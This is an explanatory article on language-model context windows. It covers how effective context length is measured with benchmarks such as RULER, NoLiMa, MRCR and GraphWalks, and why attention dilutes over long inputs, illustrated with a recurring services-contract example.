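# Context length and effective use of context in language models

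## What a context window is and what it means to use it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. The text a model has available for one response is its context. This includes the user's question, standing instructions from whoever runs the service, attached documents, the earlier conversation and the results of any searches or other tools the model has called. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model accepts at once. The leading models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, enough for several novels.

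A model may use a file poorly even when the whole file fits in the window. It may overlook a sentence, mix up two similar passages or stop following an instruction it received at the start. How often this happens depends on the model and the kind of use. The kinds of use are easy to confuse, so an example helps. Suppose a company has a 300-page services contract. Clause 14.2, on page 84, lets the customer end the contract with thirty days' notice. An amendment on page 271 changes the notice period to ninety days. A manager gives the whole file to a model and asks questions about it.

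### From prompt to answer

First a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens. Common words get few tokens, often just one, and rarer words get more. Splitting words this way keeps the network much smaller than if it had an entry for every word in every form and language, as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains. Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, estimates 250 to 500 words a page and about four tokens for every three words, but the ratio of tokens to words depends on the tokenizer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that a million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words with its current tokenizer and 750,000 with its older ones, so the same size window now holds about a quarter less text. If the contract is 110,000 words long, it takes up about 150,000 tokens with the older tokenizers and 200,000 with the current one.

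To write its answer, the model takes in the whole prompt, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. A mechanism called attention lets it use the prompt. At each step, the model scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to the current position, then mixes in information from each in proportion to its score. It does this in many successive layers. Once the model has written "the customer must give notice of", a correct answer depends on the "ninety" on page 271 getting more weight than the "thirty" on page 84.

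None of this changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and the model retains nothing of the contract after the response ends. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, calls the window a "working memory", as distinct from the training data, and explains that each turn of a conversation sends the entire history again along with the new message. The manager's second question is therefore sent with the 300 pages again. A chat application does this out of the user's sight, which is why the model seems to remember.

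A context window has to hold the model's answer as well as its input. OpenAI's documentation page for its leading model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and at most 128,000 for output. On Anthropic's models, the hidden reasoning a model writes before its visible answer also counts toward the window, as do images and tool descriptions.

What happens to a text that is too long depends on the software around the model. Anthropic's interface for developers rejects it with an error. Some chat applications discard the oldest messages. Other programs cut the text without warning. In January 2025, the software developer Simon Willison gave 63,014 tokens of code to a Qwen model that Alibaba had built to handle a million. The reply seemed to describe only the last file. The program running the model on his computer had a default limit of 2,048 tokens,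 or about four pages of a contract, and had dropped everything before that.

### Four numbers that all go by "context length"

Willison's model had a context length of a million tokens in one sense of the term and 2,048 in another. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka distinguishes four senses: the longest sequence the software will accept, the lengths of the sequences the model was trained on, the length of an actual request, and the range over which the model reliably finds and uses information for a particular task. The last is the effective context length, which can only be established by testing the model on each task.

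Language models are trained mostly on sequences much shorter than the maximum they accept. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), over 95% of pre-training tokens, which make up most of a model's training data, come in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at a length of 4,096. Its developers then extended the window with about 126 billion more, under one percent of the budget. Newer open models devote more of their training to long sequences, but shorter ones still dominate. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the context window grew from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and more than half of the training tokens in that phase went to the shortest stage, at 32,000. In the longest stage for *ZGCM-1* (2026), which reached 256,000 tokens, about 31 billion of 180 billion tokens came from sequences longer than 64,000. Whole documents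 the size of the contract are therefore rare in the training of these models. Companies with closed models may train them differently.

Some developers publish two context lengths for a model. The model card for Qwen3.5 27B gives 262,144 tokens "natively" and up to 1,010,000 with an extension. Extended contexts can work very well for simple search. The technical report on Qwen3-VL, a related model for images and video, describes a test in which the model had to find one frame inserted into a long video (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model scored 100% at up to 256,000 tokens and 99.5% when its context was extended to a million.

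Training a model at a given context length does not guarantee that it will use that length well. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares a model trained on 100 billion tokens at a length of 256,000 with one that had gone through a dedicated long-context stage. On RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, the first model stayed within about five points of the second up to 128,000 tokens but fell 14 points behind at 256,000, the length it had trained at. Adding the dedicated stage removed the deficit.

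### How the windows grew

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a context window of 2,048 tokens for all its models. To use GPT-3 on the contract, a user would have had to split it into seventy-odd pieces, with no room left in the window for a question. Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's document tool NotebookLM, recalled in a remark that Willison collected that the team could fit about 1,500 words in the context window when it started in the summer of 2022. By November 2024, it could fit 1.5 million.

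Early growth was regular enough that Rickard, in *The Context Length Observation*, proposed a counterpart to Moore's law in which context windows double about every two years. The longest windows then grew much faster than that, by about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023 to June 2025 according to Epoch AI's data, with an uncertainty range of tenfold to fiftyfold.

| Year | Model | Window (tokens) | Source |
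|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 512 | Rickard |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | Rickard |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 4,096 | Rickard |
| 2023 | GPT-4, at first | 8,192 | Rickard |
| 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | OpenAI |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | Anthropic |

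The last rows break the pattern because the strongest models of late 2026 accept less text than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did in 2024, and a tenth of what Meta's Llama 4 Scout accepted a year later. Window size is now a poor guide to how well a model handles long text, and may always have been. Epoch AI estimates that Scout's accuracy on two long-context tests fell below 80% at under 500 tokens, while OpenAI's o3, released the same month with a 200,000-token window, maintained 80% accuracy up to about 126,000 tokens.

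### Two sources of an answer

A model can answer the manager's questions from the context or from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights. It can explain what a force majeure clause is without any document, but it needs the context to give the notice period in this particular contract, because a private contract was presumably never in the training data.

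A model can combine information from its context and its weights, even within a phrase. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named a now-standard method in which a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and places only those in the prompt. The paper's system split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and added the best matches to each question, and a fairly small model then wrote the answer. On a standard set of factual questions, the system gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best model in the comparison that used only its weights, which had 11 billion parameters. The system was also right in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, helped by indirect clues in the passages or by its own weights. When it wrote about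 Hemingway, it relied on a particular passage for the start of each book title, then finished the title without depending on any one passage.

Retrieval lets a system use updated information without retraining the model, but *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) lists extra storage and inference costs as drawbacks. Retrieval can also fetch the wrong pages. A search for "how much notice must the customer give" will easily find clause 14.2, but it may miss an amendment that reads "in clause 14.2, for 'thirty' substitute 'ninety'" because the amendment shares almost no words with the question.

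A reader cannot tell whether the answer "thirty days" came from page 84 or from the many other contracts in the model's training data.

### Four uses of a context

Raschka warns that a test with one hidden fact is weak evidence of how well a model can summarise a long report or reason across several documents. In the contract example, the manager might want at least four different things, and a model could do any one of them and fail at another.

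The simplest is finding a fact, such as what notice the customer must give. The answer is in one sentence, but the file also contains notice periods for audits and price changes, and a model may return one of those instead. The best current models are very good at this in artificial tests. One test, MRCR, asks for a particular passage from a long conversation that also contains close lookalikes. In the version with seven lookalikes and between 512,000 and a million tokens of text, OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's documentation, written for models with equally large windows, still cautions that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. The contract is also harder than MRCR in one respect, because nothing in the manager's question hints that an amendment exists, and clause 14.2 looks like a perfect match.

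Suppose the customer gives notice on 1 March, and the manager asks what the customer will still owe. To answer, the model must reason over many facts: the ninety days from page 271, the fee schedule from page 190, a definition on page 6 that makes "day" mean "business day", and perhaps an exception for customers who have paid in advance. It could quote each of these correctly and still leave one out of the calculation, and the wrong total would look as plausible as the right one. Detecting that text is missing is harder still. AbsenceBench, a 2025 test that Willison describes, has a model compare a text with a copy and identify what was removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, scored 96% on lists of numbers and 40% on changes to computer code. An amendment that deletes a sentence without saying so poses much the same problem.

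A model can also use its context to learn something new, which requires more than either of the previous uses. The GPT-3 paper made this kind of in-context learning famous. The model picked up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, and could use an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. A contract can require a model to learn much more. Suppose forty pages of the contract set out a scheme for compensating the customer after outages, with tiers and caps that appear nowhere else, and the manager supplies a log of outages and asks what is due. The model has to learn the scheme and then apply it. A likely mistake is to put the contract's numbers into the formula that such contracts usually have. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* treats long contexts as one way for a model to keep learning after its release,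 and counts the present inability to do so among the biggest limits on the usefulness of AI.

The fourth use is weighing and obeying what the text says. Some passages in a file carry more authority than others. The amendment overrides clause 14.2, but an unsigned draft in an annex does not override anything. The model also has to follow the contract rather than its own prior knowledge of what contracts normally provide. It has to follow standing instructions too. If the manager opens by asking for a page reference with every answer, the model should still give one at the fortieth question. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, complained in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused beyond 25,000 to 30,000 tokens and stopped obeying its standing instructions. This was a practitioner's impression of models such as GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. But OpenAI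 also wrote, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, that earlier models sometimes mistook a new message for a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. It says Astra is better at this.

### What it costs to get this wrong

Long inputs cost money each time they are sent. At the $8 per million input tokens that Anthropic's *Models overview* lists for Claude Fable 5.2, sending the contract costs about $1.60 per question for input alone, or $80 for fifty questions. Discounts for repeated text reduce this a great deal. OpenAI, for example, charges a tenth of the normal rate for input it has stored from an earlier request. It also doubles the input price of the whole request once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, so adding a second contract of the same size would roughly quadruple the input bill. The manager pays for the extra pages even if they don't improve the answer or make it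 worse.

The larger problem is misplaced trust. Companies already use these models on legal documents, and people who provide a contract or a set of rules mostly assume that the model will follow it. They may not know how much of the text the model still has. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts a million tokens through Anthropic's developer interface but 500,000 in the Claude app, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans*. For many paying users, the app also replaces earlier messages with a summary as a conversation nears the limit, though it keeps the full history for the model to consult. Late in a long session, the manager may therefore get answers based on a summary of the contract, and it is hard to tell from those answers whether the summary includes the one changed word on page 271.

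## How effective context length is measured

An effective context length is hard to interpret without knowing the task and the passing score used to measure it. For example, results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025 with a million-token window, vary widely between tests. The model found a single hidden fact at every position in inputs of up to a million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*. When it had to pick the right passage from several near-identical ones, its accuracy fell from 80% to around 50% over the same range of input lengths, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) reports an effective length of 16,000 tokens for the model on a test whose hidden sentence shares no words with the question.

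Let S(L) be a model's average score on a task when the input is L tokens long, and let θ be the pass mark. The effective length is the largest L tested for which S(L) ≥ θ, provided the model also passes at every shorter length tested. Testers choose both the task and θ, and a sensible θ depends on how the answer will be used. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) places the cutoff where a model's reasoning degrades "in a way that is no longer desirable". A lawyer checking a notice period would place it at a much shorter length than a student who wants the gist of a novel. Testers also try only a few lengths, usually doubling each time, so when the published figure is 64,000 tokens, the true effective length can be anything from there to just under 128,000.

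### One hidden sentence

The developer Greg Kamradt popularized the needle test in 2023. He joined essays by the investor Paul Graham, inserted an unrelated sentence about San Francisco and asked the model to recall it. Repeating the test with the sentence at different depths in text of different lengths gives a grid of scores.

The test is easy because the question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the needle by matching the wording. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) points out that the needle is also easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it. In the services contract, a sentence about sandwiches between two clauses on liability would stand out in the same way.

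Passing a needle test does rule out some failures. For example, a needle near the start of Willison's prompt would have immediately revealed the silent truncation. The needle's position can also matter, because many models have used the start and end of a text better than the middle. *Needle Threading* (2024) therefore measures effective length at the worst position for its single-needle task. It calculates a separate effective length for each of its other tasks. Most of the models it tested had effective lengths far shorter than their advertised context windows.

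### Thirteen tasks and a fixed pass mark

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a broader test from a team at NVIDIA, uses programs to generate 13 kinds of task at any length. The search tasks hide lines such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". In some versions, the text contains similar lines about other magic numbers, and the model must return only the right one. In others, several numbers belong to the same name, and the model must return them all. In the contract example, the first problem is like finding the customer's notice period among those for audits and price changes, and the second is like listing every notice period in the file.

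Other tasks require more than search. In variable tracking, lines scattered through the text set X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model must name every variable that holds 12345. Contracts contain similar chains when one defined term refers to another. The word-counting tasks ask for the most frequent words in a long list, so the answer isn't in any single place in the text. The last group uses ordinary reading-comprehension questions and places the paragraph with the answer among unrelated paragraphs.

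Hsieh and colleagues tested models on 500 examples of each of the 13 tasks at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They checked whether the expected words or numbers appeared in the output, then averaged the task scores at each length. A model passed at a given length if its average was at least 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on inputs of 4,000 tokens (about eight pages).

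All 17 models in the main comparison claimed windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and ten of them passed at that length. At 128,000 tokens, only Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed, with 94.4%. GPT-4 scored 81.2% at 128,000, so its effective length was 64,000 tokens, half its window. These models are now two or more years old, and the results are mainly of historical interest, but they showed that a model could score almost perfectly on the plain needle test and still have large drops in score on other tests.

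The models made errors that a single-needle test cannot reveal. Yi-34B, an open model with a window of 200,000 tokens, often repeated one value when the question called for several. Asking it for eight items instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. At 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its answers on one counting task copied the worked example at the top of the prompt. Mistral 7B sometimes answered the same task with "the", "an" and "a", common English words that were not the most common in the list, apparently relying on its parametric knowledge instead of counting.

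A fixed threshold can make small differences look large. The company Gradient extended Llama 3 70B to a window of a million tokens, and the resulting model scored 85.4% at 32,000 tokens. This was 0.2 points below the threshold, so the model received an effective length of 16,000. With 6,500 questions at each length, the standard error is up to about 0.4 points, so a second run could easily have doubled the model's effective length.

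### Questions that share no words with the answer

In most of RULER's search tasks, a model can still find the needle by matching its wording to the question. Modarressi and colleagues wrote needles that share little wording with their questions. One needle says that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The needle doesn't mention Dresden, so the model has to connect the opera house with the city while it searches. The contract's amendment is hard to find for much the same reason, since it never uses the word "notice".

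Modarressi and colleagues compared each model with its own score on short inputs, because a model that lacks the knowledge a question requires, such as where the Semper Opera House is, will fail at any length. They defined a model's effective length as the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of its short-input score. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short inputs, so its threshold was 84.4%. Its effective length was 8,000 tokens, although its context window is 128,000, and its score fell to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. It was still one of the best of the 12 models in the main comparison, ten of which had lost more than half of their short-input score by 32,000 tokens.

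The two kinds of pass mark can rank the same models differently. In the right-hand column below, which uses scores published by Hsieh and colleagues, the relative pass mark is 85% of each model's score at 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Claimed window | Effective length, fixed mark of 85.6% | Effective length, 85% of own short-input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | at least 128K | at least 128K |
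| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 64K |
| GLM4 9B | 1M | 64K | at least 128K |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 32K | 64K |
| Llama 3 70B (Gradient) | 1M | 16K | 64K |
| LWM 7B | 1M | under 4K | 16K |

LWM, an early open model with a million-token window, never reaches the fixed mark, but its accuracy falls slowly as the input gets longer. Its effective length under the relative mark is therefore 16,000 tokens, although it scores only 73.7% at that length. GPT-4 fails the relative mark at 128,000 tokens despite scoring 81.2%. A relative mark isolates the effect of length, which researchers usually want to know, but someone choosing a model for the contract needs the absolute score.

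NoLiMa remains hard for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the NoLiMa score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. The newer but smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task from RULER, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 77.0% at 32,000 tokens. Changing how Qwen2.5-7B tracks token positions raised its NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1% without retraining, so some of the loss comes from how the model handles position. These results are weak evidence about frontier models, which are far larger and at least a generation newer.

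A model can also guess the right name. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to inputs of a million characters, very roughly 250,000 tokens, and requires the model to cite the needle along with its answer. It also adds a version with a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, so that a model relying on what it learned in training would answer incorrectly. Lengths are measured in characters because two models with different tokenizers may read quite different amounts of text at 128,000 tokens.

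### Telling near-copies apart

MRCR (multi-round coreference) tests whether a model can find the right passage among others that match the request almost as well. In OpenAI's version, the input is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs or a blog post about rocks. Two, four or eight of the requests are identical. At the end, the model has to reproduce the response to one of them, such as the third poem about tapirs. The conversation also contains stories about tapirs and poems about frogs, so the model must keep track of topic, form and order together. Finding the third of eight near-identical change orders in a contract file is a similar task.

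The score measures how closely the model's output matches the original passage. *OpenAI MRCR*, a documentation page for the open-source testing toolkit EvalScope, calls it a sequence ratio. The usual formula is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy with a missing line scores a little less. An average of 96% can therefore come from a few wrong poems, many small slips, or both.

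EvalScope's page groups the results into ranges that double in length, from 4,000–8,000 tokens up to 512,000–1,000,000. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.8% are scores for the top range, on the second version of the test with eight identical requests. For the range below it, from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, OpenAI reports 100% for Astra and 91.5% for Sol. The pass mark then determines each model's effective length on this task:

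| Pass mark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1M | 1M |
| 85% | about 512K | 1M |
| 95% | 256K or less | 1M |
| 99% | 256K or less | about 512K |

With a threshold of 85%, Sol's limit is about 512,000 tokens, and Astra has no limit within the tested range. The data don't allow a more precise estimate for Sol because a single average covers the wide upper range. Sol may do well at 550,000 tokens and badly at 950,000.

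These thresholds are absolute because the published table gives no short-input scores. A relative threshold, set at 85% of Sol's short-input score, would probably put its limit in the same place. Sol's 73.8% would meet that threshold only if its short-input score were below 87%, and it scored higher than that between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

Willison wrote on the day of Astra's release in September 2026 that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing". That seems right for picking out one of several near-copies. In April 2025, GPT-4.1 could already find single needles throughout a million-token window, but OpenAI wrote that MRCR remained hard even for advanced reasoning models. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's leading model scored close to the maximum on MRCR.

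The size of the improvement is harder to state because GPT-4.1's fall to around 50% and Astra's 96.3% may come from different versions of the test, and the number of identical requests greatly affects the difficulty. *HELM Long Context* (2025), from Stanford's CRFM, a centre that runs standard tests on many models, found this problem throughout developers' published results, which used several versions of both the needle test and MRCR. Google had reported results for Gemini 2.0 on an internal MRCR that outsiders could not run, and Meta had not said which needle test it used for Llama 4. OpenAI's table for Astra gives no MRCR scores for the Claude and Gemini models, so it supports only a comparison of Astra with Sol.

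### Following links

A model could in principle solve MRCR in one read-through by counting tapir poems as it goes, but OpenAI designed GraphWalks so that a single pass is not enough. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a long list of links between items whose names are meaningless strings of digits and letters. The model receives a starting item and must return every item a given number of steps away. To go two steps, it has to find all the links from the starting item, then search the whole list again for links from each item they lead to. The links it needs in the second search may be near the beginning of the list. This is a breadth-first search (BFS). The "parents" version is easier and asks only for the items that link directly to a given one.

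Cross-references in a contract can form a chain. Clause 9 may refer to schedule 3, which applies "subject to clause 22", and clause 22 may use a term defined on page 6. A model that misses one reference also misses everything that depends on it.

Testers score GraphWalks with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong items. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, recall is the share of correct items that the model returned, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the right answer contains ten items and the model returns eight, of which seven are correct. Precision is then 0.875, recall is 0.7 and F1 is about 0.78.

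GPT-4.1 scored 61.7% at its release, about the same as OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1. Scores have risen a great deal since. On the BFS version, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On the parents version at a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 83.3. Agentpedia, a site for developers, gives these figures from the system card that Anthropic released with Mythos 5 in June 2026.

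With a pass mark of 85, Mythos 5 has an effective length of at least a million tokens for finding direct links, but between 256,000 and a million for following chains of links (BFS). The window, model and kind of text are the same in both cases, so the 18-point difference comes from the extra steps. Opus 4.8 fails both versions at a million tokens and barely passes BFS at 256,000.

Frontier models of 2026 can find information almost perfectly in very long inputs, at least on artificial tests, but they still lose accuracy when they have to combine what they find. It is uncertain how much of the BFS loss comes from length, because a larger graph may also mean more correct items to return and more chances to make a mistake. Even a person who remembered the list perfectly could lose their place. Unlike CL-bench, none of these tests requires the model to learn and apply unfamiliar rules.

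### The first measurable decline

The most pessimistic figures come from a test with very short inputs. *Context Is What You Need* (Paulsen, 2025) proposed the "maximum effective context window", the number of tokens a model can take on a given type of problem before its performance measurably degrades. Paulsen filled prompts with more and more lines such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons", drawn from a set of 10,000 invented people and placed in random order. The models were given four kinds of task: say how many objects one person has, add up all the objects of one colour or type, add up everything, or pick out the people with a certain object, sort them by name and join their numbers into one long string.

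The 11 models included GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. A few failed with as little as 100 tokens of context, and most had lost a lot of accuracy by 1,000 tokens. Paulsen concluded that models fell short of their advertised context windows by as much as 99%. The models' ranking also changed with the question. For example, o4-mini was among the best at adding up a selection of lines but among the worst at finding one line.

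That last result is good evidence that effective length depends on the task. The 99% figure is much weaker evidence about context. Paulsen ran the single-line question on inputs of up to about 90,000 tokens but the other three only up to about 3,600, so the largest shortfalls must come from adding and sorting. A line takes perhaps nine tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt holds more than a hundred numbers. Adding that many without a calculator is hard even for a model that has read them all correctly.

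Paulsen was surprised that adding up everything proved harder than selecting some lines and adding only those, and took this as further evidence that large contexts are ineffective. But selecting lines leaves fewer numbers to add, and this simpler explanation fits the result at least as well. One test would be to spread the same hundred numbers through 100,000 tokens of filler. If accuracy stayed the same, the limit would be arithmetic. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that accuracy often declines with length even when the task stays simple and constant, but Paulsen's tasks become harder as the input grows.

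The definition also has a statistical weakness, because whether a decline is measurable depends on how many questions the tester asks. A drop from 99% to 97% can't be distinguished from noise with fifty questions at each length, but it is unmistakable with fifty thousand. The larger test therefore gives a smaller maximum effective context window for the same model. Defining the window by a stated pass mark avoids this problem.

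Paulsen's practical advice is better supported than the headline figure. An application that has to total or sort many records should process them in small batches or, better, pass them to ordinary software. GPT-5 made no mistakes on questions with under 500 tokens of data.

### Long working tasks

Artificial tests don't establish whether a model that scores well will also do well on real documents. Hsieh and colleagues wrote that they could not verify whether variable tracking and word counting, two of the tasks in their RULER benchmark, predict performance on realistic tasks, and that RULER should not be preferred to more realistic tests. Karpinska and colleagues created a more realistic test by asking readers of recently published novels to write pairs of nearly identical statements about a book, one true and one false. A model earned credit only if it judged both correctly, so random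 guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o, the best model of mid-2024, scored 55.8%. No open model scored above chance, although several did well on artificial tests.

Wrong answers on a realistic test are hard to interpret, because a mistake about a novel may come from poor judgement about the characters rather than poor use of the text. Such a test is also expensive to make, because it needs readers who know the books, and the books must be new enough that the model was not trained on them. RULER's programs, by contrast, can generate any number of new examples at any length.

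Developers have since begun to report results on long working tasks, in which the context fills up as the model works. *ProgramBench* (2026) gives a model a finished program that it can run, but not the source code, and asks it to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs include the video tool FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. According to *SpecFirst* (2026), the model also gets the program's documentation, and 248,853 hidden tests compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. During the task, the model reads the manual, tries commands, writes code and reads error messages. A detail it saw early on, such as how the program treats an empty file, may matter hours later.

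Anthropic uses ProgramBench as the long-context test in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, and reports 87.6% for Fable 5.1 and 86.3% for Fable 5. No model had fully rebuilt any program when the benchmark came out in May, so these percentages probably count hidden tests passed rather than programs completed. A rebuilt program that passes 87% of the tests may be nearly finished or may lack a whole feature.

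ProgramBench is much closer to the work people pay models to do than a list of meaningless links is, but it measures context use much less directly. A model may fail because it cannot recall something from 300,000 tokens earlier, or because it cannot write a database engine. It may also succeed despite mediocre long-range recall, since it can rerun the original program to check its behavior.

A model's use of notes also makes its effective context length harder to measure. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that the model "stays focused across millions of tokens", which is more than its window holds, so it must be relying on something besides the text in its window. In the card game Slay the Spire, access to notes saved in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. A model that is good at taking notes may need its long context less.

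The gain of 1.3 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could therefore reflect better programming, better notes, better use of a long context or chance. Running one model on the same programs several times, with its window capped at 100,000 tokens and then at a million, would come closer to isolating the effect of context. The scores would still depend partly on programming skill, and the experiment would be expensive because each run includes 200 large programs.

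## Why models accept more text than they use well

Scores fall on long inputs partly because attention has a fixed total weight to share among the tokens in the context, so every extra token leaves less for the relevant one. Scores also depend on where the relevant text appears, because a model uses text at some positions better than at others. Training contributes too, because developers need far less of it to get a model to accept a long input than to get it to use one well.

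### How attention shares its weight

For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, or vectors: a query, a key and a value. The current token's query and an earlier token's key determine the earlier token's score, and its value is the information the model mixes in:

- score of token i: s_i = q · k_i / √d
- weight of token i: w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)
- output: Σ_i w_i v_i

Here q is the query, k_i and v_i are the key and value of token i, and d is the number of entries in a key. The second step, called softmax, makes all the weights positive and add up to one. The numerator depends only on the token's own score, while every token in the context adds to the denominator.

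Suppose one relevant token scores D above the other n − 1 tokens, which all score the same. If we set their score to zero, each adds 1 to the softmax sum, and the relevant token's weight is e^D / (e^D + n − 1). This weight is half the total when e^D = n − 1, or D = ln(n − 1).

| Tokens in context | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 9.2 |
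| 200,000 | 10% | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 13.8 |

A lead of 10 makes one token count as much as 22,000 others, but in a text as long as the services contract, that token still gets only a tenth of the weight. This loss of weight as the text grows is called dilution. However, the lead a token needs to get half the weight only doubles as the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million, so a model that learns to score more sharply could offset dilution even in much longer texts.

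Attention can't stay concentrated on a few items as the number of items, n, keeps growing. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the gap between the highest and lowest score never exceeds some limit δ, every weight lies between (e^−δ)/n and (e^δ)/n, so all the weights shrink in proportion to 1/n. Scores in a real model have such a limit because its vocabulary is finite and its parameters are fixed. To illustrate the effect, the researchers trained a small network with one attention mechanism to pick the largest of up to 16 items. It put nearly all its weight on the right item at that size, but spread the weight out as they kept doubling the number of items.

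How soon this matters depends on the spread. In two of Google's small open models, Gemma 2B and 7B, Veličković and colleagues measured average spreads of 5.7 and 5.8 on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. At that length, a spread of 5.7 allows any single token at most about 7% of the weight. The widest spreads were 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger. Even a spread of 14.8 would allow one token up to 72% of the weight in a context of a million tokens. The proof therefore doesn't rule out strong focus on a single token in the parts of a model with the widest spreads, at the lengths people use today.

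The toy calculation also leaves out most of a real model. Each layer runs many separate attention mechanisms, called heads, and a few can stay sharp while the rest spread their weight widely. Early layers can combine "ninety" with the words around it, so later layers have several useful tokens to find instead of one. Training also increases the lead wherever sharper attention improves predictions. But the calculation is too optimistic in assuming that the other tokens all score the same. The contract's notice periods for audits and price changes may score nearly as high as the right one.

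### The few heads that do the finding

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified the attention heads that fetch facts from distant text. They ran needle tests on inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and tracked every head as the model wrote its answer. A head counted as copying a token if it gave the most weight to that token in the needle while the model was writing the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copied. In models from four open families (Llama 2, Yi, Qwen and Mistral), only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. These retrieval heads are related to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns.

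When Wu and colleagues then disabled the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, needle scores fell below 50% in all the models they tested this way. Disabling random other heads did far less damage. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads disabled, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them disabled, the answer was the Golden Gate Bridge instead. On the contract, the same failure might well produce a fluent sentence giving "thirty days", since many contracts use that period.

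Disabling retrieval heads also lowered Mistral 7B's performance on more ordinary tasks, reducing scores on questions about recent news articles by as much as 23%. It hardly affected knowledge questions that the model answered directly from its weights, but badly hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which the model keeps referring back to the question and its own earlier steps.

The models sometimes failed even when no attention heads were disabled. In some of these cases, the retrieval heads attended to the wrong passage. In others, they put most of their weight on the first token of the input, which researchers call an attention sink. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head still has to put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant, and that is usually the first token.

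This evidence covers only verbatim copying in small models from 2023 and early 2024. An attention head that linked the Semper Opera House to Dresden, as the NoLiMa test requires, could score zero on this measure.

### Dilution in a working model

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of short documents and identify the one that answers a question. The collections had 256 documents in training and up to 10,000 (about a million tokens) in the tests. At the layer where the model settles on its answer, they separated the right document's contribution to the attention output from that of all the other documents.

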